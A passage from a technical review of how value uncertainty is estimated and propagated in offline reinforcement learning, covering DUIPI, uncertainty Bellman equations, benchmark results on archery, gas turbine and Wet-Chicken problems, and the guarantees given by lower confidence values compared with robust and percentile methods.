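The subtraction removes the environment's own randomness. Even if we knew the model perfectly, some next states would be worth more than others, and the first part of *u* includes this spread. With a single possible model, the two parts are equal and *u* is zero.

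Consider a contest with a qualifying round and a final, which gives the same figures as the paper's example. The chance of qualifying is 0.6 or 0.7, and the chance of winning the final is 0.4 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally likely. Winning the final earns a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Reaching the final therefore has a value of 40 or 50, with a variance of 25. Entering the contest has a value of 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.69.

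| Method | Local term on entering | Passed back from the final | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recursion | −0.56 | 16.25 | 15.69 | 3.96 |
| DUIPI | 5.06 | 10.56 | 15.63 | 3.95 |
| Zhou, Li and Wang's bound | 5.06 | 16.25 | 21.31 | 4.62 |
| Original uncertainty Bellman equation, Q_max = 100 | 109.89 | 65.66 | 175.55 | 13.25 |

DUIPI is almost exact here because only one of the two next states has an uncertain value, so ignoring correlations between next values causes no error. The other two methods weight the final's variance by 0.65 instead of 0.65², so their variance estimates are too high. The exact recursion also uses 0.65, but a negative local term offsets the excess.

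Luis and colleagues also proved that the solution of the 2020 equation is never smaller than their own. Both equations pass variances back in the same way, so their solutions differ only because of their local terms. The 2020 term minus theirs is the average over models of Var(V_p(*s′*) − V̄(*s′*)), which can't be negative because it is an average of variances. They write that this difference is zero only if there is no model uncertainty or if the system and the policy are both deterministic. But it is also zero, and the 2020 bound exact, if in each model all the next values differ from their means by the same amount, as they do when every path leads to the same uncertain state.

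The subtracted term therefore accounts for correlations between next values, but calculating it requires knowing how those values vary together within each model. Luis and colleagues draw N models, solve the Bellman equation for each, and then solve it twice more, once for the average value and once for the variance. Taking the variance of the N sampled values directly would need only N + 1 solutions and no assumption about independence. If the values are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five models is typically off by about 35 per cent, and one estimated from a hundred by about 7 per cent.

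In the exploration experiments by Luis and colleagues, the recursion did at least as well as the direct estimate for every N tested. They suggest that its local terms are less sensitive to the number of samples. The recursion also beat the 2020 bound on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at every step and must keep choosing "right" to reach a distant reward. The agent never returns to a square within an episode, so this experiment doesn't test the recursion on problems with recurring states.

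### What a loop does to the variance equations

The exact recursion assumes, as stated earlier, that errors in the transition estimates are independent across states and that no state recurs within an episode. Counts and Dirichlet priors satisfy the first assumption, but a model that generalises from one state to its neighbours doesn't.

The derivation uses these assumptions when it groups cases by next state. Arriving in *s′* is evidence for models in which *s′* is likely. If those models also give *s′* an unusual value, the cases grouped under *s′* no longer have average V̄(*s′*) or variance U(*s′*).

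Luis and colleagues call the ban on revisits non-restrictive because adding the time step to the state removes all loops. But unless the dynamics change over time, this satisfies the second assumption but violates the first, since the copies of a state share the same unknown probabilities. In their paper on value distributions, Luis and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities and the next values are correlated in general and say they "side-step" the issue by restricting the class of problems.

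For example, a machine earns 1 at the start of every hour until it breaks for good. Its probability of surviving each hour is either 0.75 or 0.85, and both are equally plausible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 3.08 in the first case and 4.26 in the second.

| Method | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving both models | 3.67 | 0.59 |
| Second-order formulas | 3.66 | 0.57 |
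| Zhou, Li and Wang's bound | 3.57 | 0.27 |
| Exact recursion, using the average of the two values | 3.67 | 0.50 |
| Exact recursion, using the value of the average model | 3.57 | none (variance −0.003) |

The supposed upper bound is less than half the true standard deviation. It is calculated as if the chance of surviving this hour were unrelated to the value of a working machine an hour later, although the same unknown probability determines both. Without loops, the average of the values equals the value of the average model, so the exact recursion could use either. Here the two differ by only 0.09, but with one the recursion gives a roughly correct answer and with the other it gives a negative variance.

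Negative variances occur in practice. In the longer version of their paper, Luis and colleagues note that a Dirichlet prior violates the assumption that states are never revisited, since it gives every transition some probability. They therefore replace negative local terms with zero. In the machine example, this makes the standard deviation zero, so a cautious planner would treat the value as certain.

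Uncertain rewards cause the same problem. For the single looping state from the earlier example, the uncertainty Bellman equation gives the same underestimate as DUIPI, because the only transition has probability 1, which squaring doesn't change.

Luis and colleagues tested their method on a problem with loops, a row of seven connected rooms that the agent explores for 40 steps at a time. Their method earned more reward than the alternatives over 5,000 episodes. They say the direct estimate did poorly because its larger variances made the agent explore for longer. But the direct estimate allows revisits, so its larger variances were probably closer to the truth. Underestimating uncertainty can help an explorer by stopping it from exploring too long, whereas it would make a cautious planner subtract too little from its value estimates.

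### Recent work on the independence assumptions

Keeping the covariances is one way to avoid the problem. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) updates the covariance matrix of the value function along with its mean. According to the paper, the same approach could track skewness, the kind of asymmetry seen in the pump's value, but this would require higher-order tensors and could be computationally demanding.

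Another approach is to identify problems in which the correlations vanish. *Statistical field theory for Markov decision processes under uncertainty* (Stamatescu, 2025) applies methods from physics to the posterior distribution of values. Under certain assumptions, the values of different state-action pairs become independent as the number of states goes to infinity. This gives some support to Hans and Udluft's view that the correlations are often small, but a limit for infinitely many states is weak evidence about a six-state river or a large plant that keeps returning to the same few conditions.

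*Epistemic Bellman Operators* (2025) brings several practical algorithms into one framework by defining a Bellman update for whole distributions of values. It proves that this update is a contraction, so repeating it leads to a single answer. Convergence doesn't guarantee that this answer is the true posterior distribution, just as DUIPI's variances can converge to the wrong numbers.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the transition probabilities as random variables and uses a risk measure of a policy's return as the objective, without first reducing the uncertainty to a variance. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) keeps the older assumption that errors at different steps are independent, and derives its own uncertainty Bellman equation, in which the variances of these errors add up with a discount of γ².

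If a tabular problem is small enough to solve many times, sampling models is the simplest way to get a reliable variance. The second-order formulas need less computation if the log is large. The recursions are most useful when the problem is too big for either method and the agent rarely returns to the same uncertain states. The table compares the methods for a fixed policy, where N is the number of sampled models.

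| Method | Covariance between one action's probabilities | Covariance between next values | Covariance between estimates and later values (loops) | What it computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUIPI | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | An approximation that can err either way | About the same as ordinary planning |
| Full-covariance propagation | Kept | Kept | Kept | A first-order approximation | Repeated products with a matrix of all Q-values, probabilities and rewards |
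| Second-order formulas | Kept | Kept | Kept | Approximate bias and variance | One matrix inversion |
| Original uncertainty Bellman equation | Covered by a bound | Covered by a bound | Dropped | An upper bound if there are no loops | Two Bellman solutions |
| Zhou, Li and Wang's bound | Kept | Covered by a bound | Dropped | A tighter upper bound if there are no loops | Two Bellman solutions |
| Exact recursion | Kept | Kept | Dropped | The posterior variance if there are no loops | N + 2 Bellman solutions |
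| Variance of sampled values | Kept | Kept | Kept | The posterior variance, apart from sampling error | N + 1 Bellman solutions |

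## Results on benchmark problems

A planner with inaccurate standard deviations can still find a good policy, so researchers also test how much reward the cautious policies earn. They usually generate a log from a problem they know exactly, compute a policy from the log alone, and run it on the true problem. They repeat this with many logs to measure the average and worst results.

### Archery with full-covariance propagation

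Schneegass and colleagues ran the full method on two versions of the archery target. In the stochastic version, the archer performs an action other than the chosen one a quarter of the time. In the deterministic version, the archer always performs the chosen action, although shots can still miss. The table gives the average reward over 50 trials.

| Version | Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1/2 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
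|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Stochastic | 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Stochastic | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic | 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Deterministic | 100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deterministic | 500 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
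| Deterministic | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Deterministic | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The best possible policy earns 0.31 in the stochastic version and 0.50 in the deterministic one. With 2,500 observations, the cautious planner matched both figures, while ordinary planning earned 0.27 and 0.44. In the stochastic version, the cautious planner earned 0.29 with 1,000 observations, more than ordinary planning earned with 2,500.

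The pessimistic planner earns more on average than the ordinary one because ordinary planning maximises average reward only in the estimated model, where lucky hits on the border mislead it. Caution raises the true average if the errors that mislead the planner also have large standard deviations, as those on the border do. Otherwise, it lowers the average somewhat but produces fewer bad policies.

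Hans later repeated the stochastic experiment with 1,000 trials and also found that caution stopped the planner from aiming at the border because of lucky hits there. The thesis applies both the full method and DUIPI to archery but doesn't specify which one produced these results.

Too much caution ruins the policy because the archer stops shooting. Moving the arrowhead always earns zero, so its value carries no uncertainty penalty. Suppose the log contains four shots from the centre, two of which hit. The estimated hit rate is 0.5, and the counting formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29. With ξ = 2, the penalised value of shooting is 0.5 − 2 × 0.29 = −0.08, so the planner selects moving instead. Shooting becomes worthwhile after six shots with three hits if ξ = 2, but only after 28 shots with 14 hits if ξ = 5. A log of 100 observations averages less than one for each of the 125 combinations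 of square and action.

The low rewards support this explanation. With 100 observations and ξ = 5, the deterministic version earned 0.09, whereas an archer who shot every time from a randomly chosen square would earn about 0.24.

The best ξ therefore depends on the size of the log. In the stochastic version, it was 1/2 with 100 observations and between 1 and 2 with 2,500, because a longer log gives smaller standard deviations, so the same ξ subtracts less. Setting ξ to 2 was ideal for the largest log but reduced the planner's reward by almost two thirds on the smallest.

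### Gas turbine control with full-covariance propagation

Schneegass and colleagues also tried the full method on gas turbine control, using 10,000 observations. They divided each of four state variables into four, five or six intervals, which gives 256, 625 or 1,296 states. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting or with a Dirichlet prior (α = 1). The table again shows averages over 50 trials.

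| States | Estimates | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Counting | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| 625 | Counting | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| 1,296 | Counting | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| 256 | α = 1 | 0.720 | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| 625 | α = 1 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.787 | 0.771 |
| 1,296 | α = 1 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.779 |

Ordinary planning did best with the finest grid, but the cautious planner did best with the coarsest, where each state has more observations. With counting, its reward on the coarsest grid was still rising at ξ = 5, the largest weight tested. Setting α = 1 had little effect on the reward there but lowered it by about 0.04 on the finer grids, because this prior's influence grows with the number of states.

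A reference controller earned 0.53. With 100,000 observations, Q-learning and prioritised sweeping, two standard methods that store values in a table, earned between 0.657 and 0.745, and three neural-network methods earned between 0.851 and 0.861. The best cautious policy came close to the best neural network with a tenth of the data.

The figure of 0.855 is the best result from 42 combinations of grid, prior and weight. A company that has only a log can't find the best combination by trying them all on the turbine. But every positive weight that Schneegass and colleagues tested beat ordinary planning (ξ = 0) on every grid and with both kinds of estimate.

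### DUIPI on Wet-Chicken

Hans and Udluft tested DUIPI on the canoeing problem Wet-Chicken, using rivers of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. At each step, the canoeist earns a reward equal to the distance from the start, but has to start again after going over the waterfall. The canoeist can drift, hold position, paddle back, or move one square left or right. The current increases from zero at the left bank to almost three squares per step at the right. Turbulence is strongest at the left, where it shifts the canoe a random distance of up to 3.5 squares upstream or downstream.

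On the smaller river, a canoeist in the last square before the waterfall, at the left bank, has a one-in-seven chance of going over even when paddling back hard. If the log contains three such attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that none of them ended in a fall. The risk estimated from counts is then zero, and an ordinary planner heads for the most rewarding square on the river.

Hans and Udluft generated the logs by random paddling, ran each policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Both DUIPI and the full method could achieve higher average rewards than ordinary planning, although some of DUIPI's results were worse than the full method's.

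To see how often planning produces poor policies, they also plotted the average rewards of 10,000 policies for the smaller river, each computed from 40,000 observations. These policies almost certainly came from DUIPI, since the full method would have needed about four months to compute them. A second plot compared the mean reward with the 10th percentile, the level that nine out of ten policies exceed. Setting ξ = 0.5 gave fewer poor policies and a higher mean than ordinary planning. Setting ξ = 1 gave even fewer poor policies, but a lower mean than ξ = 0.5.

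Large weights worked badly with small logs, as they did in archery. Hans and Udluft explain that the uncertainties then far outweigh the Q-values in the choice of action. Random paddling made this worse because it keeps the canoe near the start most of the time. Uncertainty is therefore lowest in the part of the river where rewards are also lowest, so a very cautious policy stays there. Hans and Udluft suggest that collecting data more intelligently could help, but a user with a fixed log can't do that.

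### DUIPI against other cautious methods

Scholl and colleagues compared DUIPI with several other ways of using uncertainty. The project began with Scholl's 2021 master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, which put all the algorithms into one Python framework.

Like DUIPI, some of the competing algorithms lower the values of uncertain actions, but they measure uncertainty only by the number of observations. RaMDP subtracts from each reward a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of this number. R-MIN gives the lowest possible value to any state-action pair that appears at most three times in the log.

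Other methods stay close to the behaviour policy. SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping") copies the behaviour policy's probability for every action with too few observations and optimises only the rest. Soft-SPIBB can change any action's probability but limits the total change in each state, and changes to uncertain actions count for more. Scholl and colleagues' variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, counts only increases in an action's probability, so making an uncertain action less likely doesn't count towards the limit.

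They ran every algorithm 10,000 times and reported the mean performance and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean over the worst 1 per cent of runs, in this case the worst 100. If 9,900 runs earn 40 and the other 100 earn 5 on average, the overall mean is 39.65, still close to 40, but the 1%-CVaR is 5.

The first benchmark generated a new random problem for each run, with 50 states and four actions. Each action led to one of four possible next states. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, so the best policy took the quickest route. The behaviour policy performed about nine tenths of the way from a random policy to the optimum. Scholl and colleagues then turned another state into a second goal, which the behaviour policy had not been designed to reach. The second benchmark was Wet-Chicken on a river of 5 by 5 squares. Its behaviour policy steered towards the middle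 of the river and chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. This policy had a value of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a random policy and 43.1 for the optimum.

| | Random problems | Wet-Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| DUIPI's caution weight | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best mean | Methods that lower the values of uncertain actions | RaMDP |
| Best 1%-CVaR, little data | Methods that stay close to the behaviour policy | Methods that stay close to the behaviour policy |
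| Best 1%-CVaR, much data | DUIPI | Methods that stay close to the behaviour policy |

On both benchmarks, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best among the methods that stay close to the behaviour policy. These methods have an advantage when data are scarce because they fall back on a policy that already works reasonably well. DUIPI has no such fallback, but its variances become more informative with more data, and it eventually had the best worst-case results on the random problems.

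Scholl and colleagues attribute DUIPI's weak results on Wet-Chicken to the difficulty of estimating variance in a more complex environment. One likely reason is that Wet-Chicken never ends, unlike the random problems, which end at a goal, and the canoe keeps returning to the same few squares. DUIPI's variances are least reliable in this situation, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. RaMDP earned a higher mean on Wet-Chicken without computing the variance of a value, so DUIPI's extra calculations brought no benefit there.

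These results are consistent with the earlier success on Wet-Chicken, because Hans and Udluft compared DUIPI only with ordinary planning and the full method. Ordinary planning was also very unsafe in the later test, where its 1%-CVaR on Wet-Chicken was too low to appear on the published graph.

Scholl and colleagues chose the weights of 0.1 and 0.5 by searching for the best performance on each benchmark. The other algorithms also had tuned settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it measures DUIPI's performance with a well-chosen ξ rather than the performance a user would get from a single log. They also used one weight for all log sizes, although the archery results suggest that the best weight changes with the amount of data.

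### Actions that nobody tried

For this comparison, Scholl and colleagues used the version of DUIPI that bans actions missing from the log. Without the ban, such actions can look attractive because the Dirichlet prior spreads its imaginary observations evenly over all states. The planner therefore treats an untried action as a jump to a random state, and in a bad state that jump looks better than any action in the log.

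Suppose the canoe is in a square where a well-tested action is worth 20. The discounted values of the 25 possible next squares are known, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. If the imaginary observations total four and the move itself earns nothing, an untried action has an estimated value of 30. The correct standard deviation of that estimate is only 2.2, because averaging over many squares evens out their differences. DUIPI ignores the covariances between the probabilities and gets 13.3. With ξ = 0.5, subtracting half of this from 30 still leaves 23.3, which is more than 20, so the planner chooses the untried action even though DUIPI greatly overstates its uncertainty.

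The ban improved the results so consistently that Scholl and colleagues report only the corrected version. The problem doesn't arise in a model that gives untried actions no transitions, such as the counting model in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Such an action has no future value, so it is unattractive in a benchmark without negative rewards.

A single observation lifts the ban, although the prior still dominates the estimate. If the action in the example led once to a square worth 15, its estimated value would be (4 × 30 + 15)/5 = 27. Before any penalty is applied, the estimate would fall below 20 only after nine such outcomes. The ban therefore helps with actions that the behaviour policy never takes, but much less with those it takes once or twice by accident.

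### Benchmarks since 2023

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, used the 5-by-5 river, a 25-state grid and a 376-state resource-gathering problem. They concentrated on SPIBB and did not include DUIPI, but their results confirm that ordinary planning is unreliable. In all three problems, the worst 1 per cent and worst 10 per cent of ordinary planning's runs averaged well below the behaviour policy's performance for several log sizes.

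*Robust Probabilistic Shielding* (2026) tests DUIPI with and without a safety filter called a shield. For each action, the shield calculates the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, over all the models that fit the log. It rules out actions for which this probability is too low. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The paper reports that shielding improved both average and worst-case performance in most cases across its four benchmarks, especially with small logs.

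The shield provides information that DUIPI can't get from a log without accidents. If the canoe never goes over the waterfall in the log, DUIPI can't take the value of that outcome into account.

### Judging a policy without running it

Value uncertainty can also help a user decide whether to trust a finished policy. In experiments from 2011, Hans tested whether a program could identify good policies without running them, using what the thesis calls self-assessment. Simply choosing the policy with the highest estimated value tends to favour policies whose logs contained the errors that most inflated their estimates, just as the maximum in ordinary planning favours overestimated actions.

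Hans generated 25 logs by random exploration and computed an ordinary policy from each. Hans then ranked the policies once by their estimated value, averaged over all states, and once by the same average after subtracting three standard deviations from each state's value. To check the rankings, Hans ran the policies on the true problem. The procedure was repeated 400 times, giving 10,000 policies in total. The thesis doesn't specify whether the standard deviations came from the full method or DUIPI.

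In archery with 300 observations, a randomly chosen policy earned 0.39 on average. The policy with the highest estimated value earned 0.43, and the one with the highest lower value (the estimate minus its uncertainty) earned 0.48. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, choosing by estimated value led to poor policies because more of the logs contained lucky hits from the border, but choosing by the lower value still led to good ones. On a one-dimensional version of Wet-Chicken, choosing by estimated value was worse than choosing at random, and subtracting the uncertainty again fixed this.

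Choosing policies by their lower value failed in the Trap maze, where the best route detours around the trap. Some logs contain no accidental slip into the trap, and policies learned from them take a shortcut right past it. With 300 or 500 observations, the lower value helped to reject these policies. With 1,000 or 2,000, choosing by the lower value tended to select them, though less often than choosing by the plain estimate did.

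More data made the ranking worse because the standard deviations shrank even when the log still contained no slip at the trap. With the prior used in these experiments (α = 0.01), twenty moves past the trap without a slip give an estimated slip probability of 0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The true probability is 0.05, far more than three standard deviations above the estimate, yet 36 per cent of runs of twenty moves past the trap contain no slip. Hans notes that a larger ξ would help here but could let the uncertainty dominate when there are fewer observations.

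A company could use self-assessment to block a new policy until its lower value exceeds a required minimum. Choosing among policies from separate logs is less useful for problems with few states. As Hans points out, pooling all the observations and computing one policy from them is usually better.

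## What the lower confidence value guarantees, compared with robust methods

A company that wants to install a learned controller needs to know how badly the controller might perform. Schneegass and colleagues answer with the lower confidence value, which they describe as a guaranteed performance. Hans and Udluft write the guarantee as

$$\Pr\bigl(Q_{\text{true}}(s,a)>Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q(s,a)\bigr)=F(\xi)$$

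where Q_true is the policy's unknown Q-value on the real system and F depends on the distribution of the errors. Both papers offer the normal distribution only as an example. F(ξ) is then the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than ξ standard deviations above its mean. This is 84.1 per cent for ξ = 1, 97.7 per cent for ξ = 2 and 99 per cent for ξ = 2.33. Scholl and colleagues print the probability as 1 − F(ξ), but this must be a slip, because a larger ξ would then make the claim less likely to hold. In their own test they use 2.33 for 99 per cent.

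The claim is about the expected return, so a single run can still earn less than the limit through bad luck. The claim also depends on several assumptions, most of which fail to some degree in practice.

### When the errors aren't normal

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check the claim exactly. An action leads to one of three final states. Two give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives −1. The Dirichlet counts, including imaginary observations, are 10, 10 and 1, so the estimated value is 0.190 with a standard deviation of 0.057. Because there is only one step and the rewards are known, the value is linear in the probabilities, so the standard deviation is exact. If we also accept the prior, the claim can fail only because of the shape of the value's distribution.

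| ξ | Lower confidence value | Probability if errors were normal | Actual probability | Minimum for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 | 84.1% | 85.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.077 | 97.7% | 94.9% | 80% |
| 2.33 | 0.058 | 99.0% | 96.4% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 99.87% | 98.3% | 90% |

At one standard deviation the limit is slightly safer than the normal distribution implies, but at three it fails about thirteen times as often as it should. The action is worth at most 0.25, and much less if the loss is common, so the errors have a long tail on the low side, which is the side that matters to a cautious planner. A larger ξ makes the limit safer in absolute terms but makes the stated probability less accurate.

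The last column comes from Cantelli's inequality, by which any quantity falls ξ or more standard deviations below its mean with a probability of at most 1/(1 + ξ²). For ξ = 2, this guarantees only 80 per cent confidence. The bound is tight, because a quantity that lies two standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.2, and half a standard deviation above it with probability 0.8, reaches it exactly. To get 99 per cent without assuming a distribution, the user would need ξ² = 99, or ξ ≈ 9.95. A weight that large would make most policies useless, since ξ = 5 already stopped the archer from shooting when the log was small.

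### The standard deviation and the prior

In longer problems, the first-order approximation adds further error. For the pump, full-covariance propagation gave a value of 4.11 and a standard deviation of 3.20, so with ξ = 2 the lower confidence value is −2.3. This limit is correct but uninformative, because the pump earns money when it runs and costs nothing when it stops, so its value can hardly be negative. The approximation can also make the limit too high, since the estimated value can be biased upwards, as the second-order formulas showed.

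DUIPI introduces further errors because it leaves out covariances. In the loop example, a nominal 97.7 per cent limit held only about 63 per cent of the time, even though the errors were exactly normally distributed.

No formula can correct a bad prior either. Suppose the log behind the three-outcome example contains nine visits to each of the paying states and none to the losing one, so that any count for the loss comes from the prior. If the prior adds one imaginary observation per state, the lower confidence value at ξ = 3 is 0.020. If it adds 0.01 per state, the weight that Hans used in the Trap maze, the value is 0.229. If the true probability of a loss is 5 per cent, the action is worth 0.19, which is above the first limit and well below the second. At that probability, 40 per cent of logs with 18 observations would contain no losses.

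### One state-action pair at a time

F(ξ) applies to each state-action pair separately. The 5-by-5 river in Wet-Chicken has 125 pairs. With ξ = 2, all 125 limits would hold together about 6 per cent of the time if the errors were independent, and 97.7 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated. A joint guarantee therefore needs the covariances, as Schneegass and colleagues noted, but DUIPI discards them.

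A user who always starts the system in the same state needs only one lower confidence limit at the end. But the planner compares the limits of many actions while planning, and it tends to choose an action whose limit is too high.

### Choosing the policy from the same data

Suppose ten slot machines all have a true average payout of 0, and a planner estimates each average from logged data, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. For a machine chosen before seeing the data, a lower limit of the estimate minus 2 is below the true average 97.7 per cent of the time. But the planner picks the machine with the highest limit. Because the true averages are equal, that limit is below the true average only if all the others are too. The probability of this is 79 per cent with ten machines and 10 per cent with a hundred.

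This is the frequentist reading of the claim, in which the real system is fixed and the confidence level is how often the limit would hold over many possible logs. It applies to a policy that the user chose before seeing the data. If the planner used the log to choose the policy, F(ξ) is higher than the share of logs for which the limit holds. Evaluating the policy on a separate part of the data, as Mannor and colleagues suggested for the catalogue company, corrects this.

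In the Bayesian reading, the log is fixed and the guarantee concerns the share of plausible systems in which the limit holds. The log determines which policy the planner chooses, so once we have the log, choosing that policy doesn't change the posterior distribution of its value. If the prior is right and the posterior probability is correct, choosing the policy from the same log therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

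The two readings differ because a good prior corrects for lucky estimates in advance. If we believe that payouts vary between machines with a standard deviation of 1 around 0, the posterior halves every estimate and reduces its standard deviation to 0.71. A lucky estimate of 3 then gives a limit of 0.09 instead of 1. For the ten machines that all pay 0, the highest limit is wrong in about 2 per cent of logs instead of 21 per cent. If we believe that payouts vary with a standard deviation of 10, the posterior lowers each estimate by only 1 per cent, and the highest limit is wrong almost as often as without the prior.

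A count-based version of DUIPI has no prior, so it allows only the frequentist reading, and selection invalidates that reading. A Dirichlet prior allows the Bayesian reading, but the probability is then an average over the systems the prior describes and may be far off for the one plant the company owns. The 2010 check by Schneegass and colleagues couldn't reveal such an error because its test problems came from the planner's own prior.

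### The worst model in a set

Robust MDPs avoid most of these premises. The user first constructs an ambiguity set 𝒫 of models that contains the true model P* with probability at least 1 − δ. For any policy π and state *s*, the worst-case value is

$$L^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^\pi_P(s)$$

If P* is in the set, it is one of the models over which we take the minimum, so the policy's true value can't be lower than the minimum. This is true for every policy and every state, and all these statements depend on the same event, namely that the set contains P*. Therefore

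$$\Pr\bigl(V^\pi_{P^*}(s)\ge L^\pi(s)\text{ for all }\pi\text{ and }s\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The guarantee stays just as strong if the planner chooses the policy from the same data, and if the company rejects that policy and asks for another. It does not rely on a normal distribution or a linear approximation, and it holds in the frequentist sense if the set's coverage does.

It also stays within what is physically possible. Suppose the pump's owner is 95 per cent sure that the chance of staying on is at least 0.4 and that a running hour earns at least 0.8, but can't rule out that a stopped pump never restarts. In the worst case, the value *V* of the running pump satisfies *V* = 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.9*V*), which gives 0.5, a modest figure but a more useful one than −2.3.

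Increasing ξ doesn't always bring the policy closer to a worst-case optimal one, although Hans and Udluft write that it does. A very large ξ leads to the least uncertain policy, even if that policy is poor. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0 and another gives a reward known to lie between 1 and 3, with an estimate of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A worst-case planner takes the second action, because its worst reward is 1. With ξ = 5, that action's lower confidence value is −0.5, so the cautious planner takes the first.

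The robust guarantee still requires a set that really contains the true model with the stated probability. If a prior determines the set, a bad prior ruins it too. The set also has to be computationally manageable. The general problem of finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers therefore mostly use rectangular sets, in which each state-action pair has its own set of transition probabilities and the worst case can combine them freely. The planner can then find the worst case inside each Bellman update, one pair at a time:

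$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Rectangular sets make the planner overcautious because they allow every pair to be at its worst at once, which is very unlikely if the estimates err independently. Requiring confidence that all the sets hold together adds to the caution. The usual way to get this confidence is the union bound, under which the chance that at least one set fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. To be 95 per cent sure of all 125 sets on the small river, the user must allow each a failure probability of only 0.05/125, or 0.04 per cent. For a one-sided normal limit, this means 3.35 standard deviations instead of 1.64.

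A third source of caution is the shape of the sets. In the three-outcome example, Lobo and colleagues set the confidence at 80 per cent and built a standard set from the posterior, containing all models whose probabilities differ from the average by at most 0.277 in total. The worst model in this set has a loss probability of 0.18, which gives a robust value of 0.025. The action has an 80 per cent probability of exceeding a value of about 0.153 (the paper prints 0.17) and a 98 per cent probability of exceeding 0.025, so the robust value is much more cautious than the requested confidence requires.

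The set is too large because it covers errors in every direction, including those that barely affect this action's value, such as moving probability from one rewarding state to the other. Lobo and colleagues prove that this excess grows with the number of states. With large logs and a 95 per cent level for a single state-action pair, a set built to contain the model must extend further than the percentile requires in at least one direction, by a factor of 1.7 for four states, 3.7 for 25 and 6.7 for 100.

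### Penalties inside every update

A simpler way to obtain a lower bound is to subtract a penalty in every Bellman update, as pessimistic value iteration does. Take one policy, and suppose that in every state the penalty is at least as large as the error that the estimated model introduces in that update. Let *v̂* be the penalised values after convergence, *V* the true values, and *D* the largest amount by which *v̂* exceeds *V* in any state. Since the penalised update never gives more than an update with the true model,

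$$\hat v(s)-V(s)\le\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s)\bigl[\hat v(s')-V(s')\bigr]\le\gamma D$$

This also applies to the state with the largest excess, so *D* ≤ γ*D*. Because γ is below 1, *D* can't be positive, so the penalised values are lower bounds in every state. Lobo and colleagues use a matrix version of this argument.

The slot machines show how such a bound compares with uncertainty propagation. Each machine has an estimated payout of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are normal and independent. The discount factor is 0.9, and the user wants a 97.7 per cent limit. The player either uses one machine forever or cycles through ten.

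| Method | One machine | Ten machines in turn |
|---|---|---|
| DUIPI with ξ = 2 | 9.54 | 9.54 |
| Exact standard deviation with ξ = 2 | 8.00 | 9.34 |
| Penalty in every update | 8.00 | 7.16 |

With one machine, the same error recurs at every play, so adding the penalties is correct and DUIPI's limit is far too high. With ten machines, the errors partly cancel, but the penalties are still added in full. Because all ten limits must hold at once, the union bound also raises each penalty from 2 to 2.84 standard deviations. The resulting limit is safe but more than two units lower than the one from the exact calculation.

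Methods that subtract penalties don't automatically have this guarantee. Scholl and colleagues chose the constant in RaMDP's penalty to perform well, using 0.05 on their random problems and 2 on Wet-Chicken. A penalty that reliably covers the error would have to depend on how much the values of the possible next states differ. RaMDP began as an approximation to the robust problem of maximising the improvement over an existing policy in the worst model of a rectangular set. Its inventors turned to it after showing that the robust problem is NP-hard. R-MIN gives rarely observed pairs the lowest possible value, which is certainly a lower bound for them, but it subtracts nothing from a pair that occurs four times.

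### A percentile in place of a worst case

The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the highest return that it exceeds with probability 1 − δ over the plausible models. This is close to what the lower confidence value is meant to maximise, but it uses the actual percentile instead of a multiple of the standard deviation. It too is NP-hard to optimise. Lobo and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it with an update that takes a percentile at every step:

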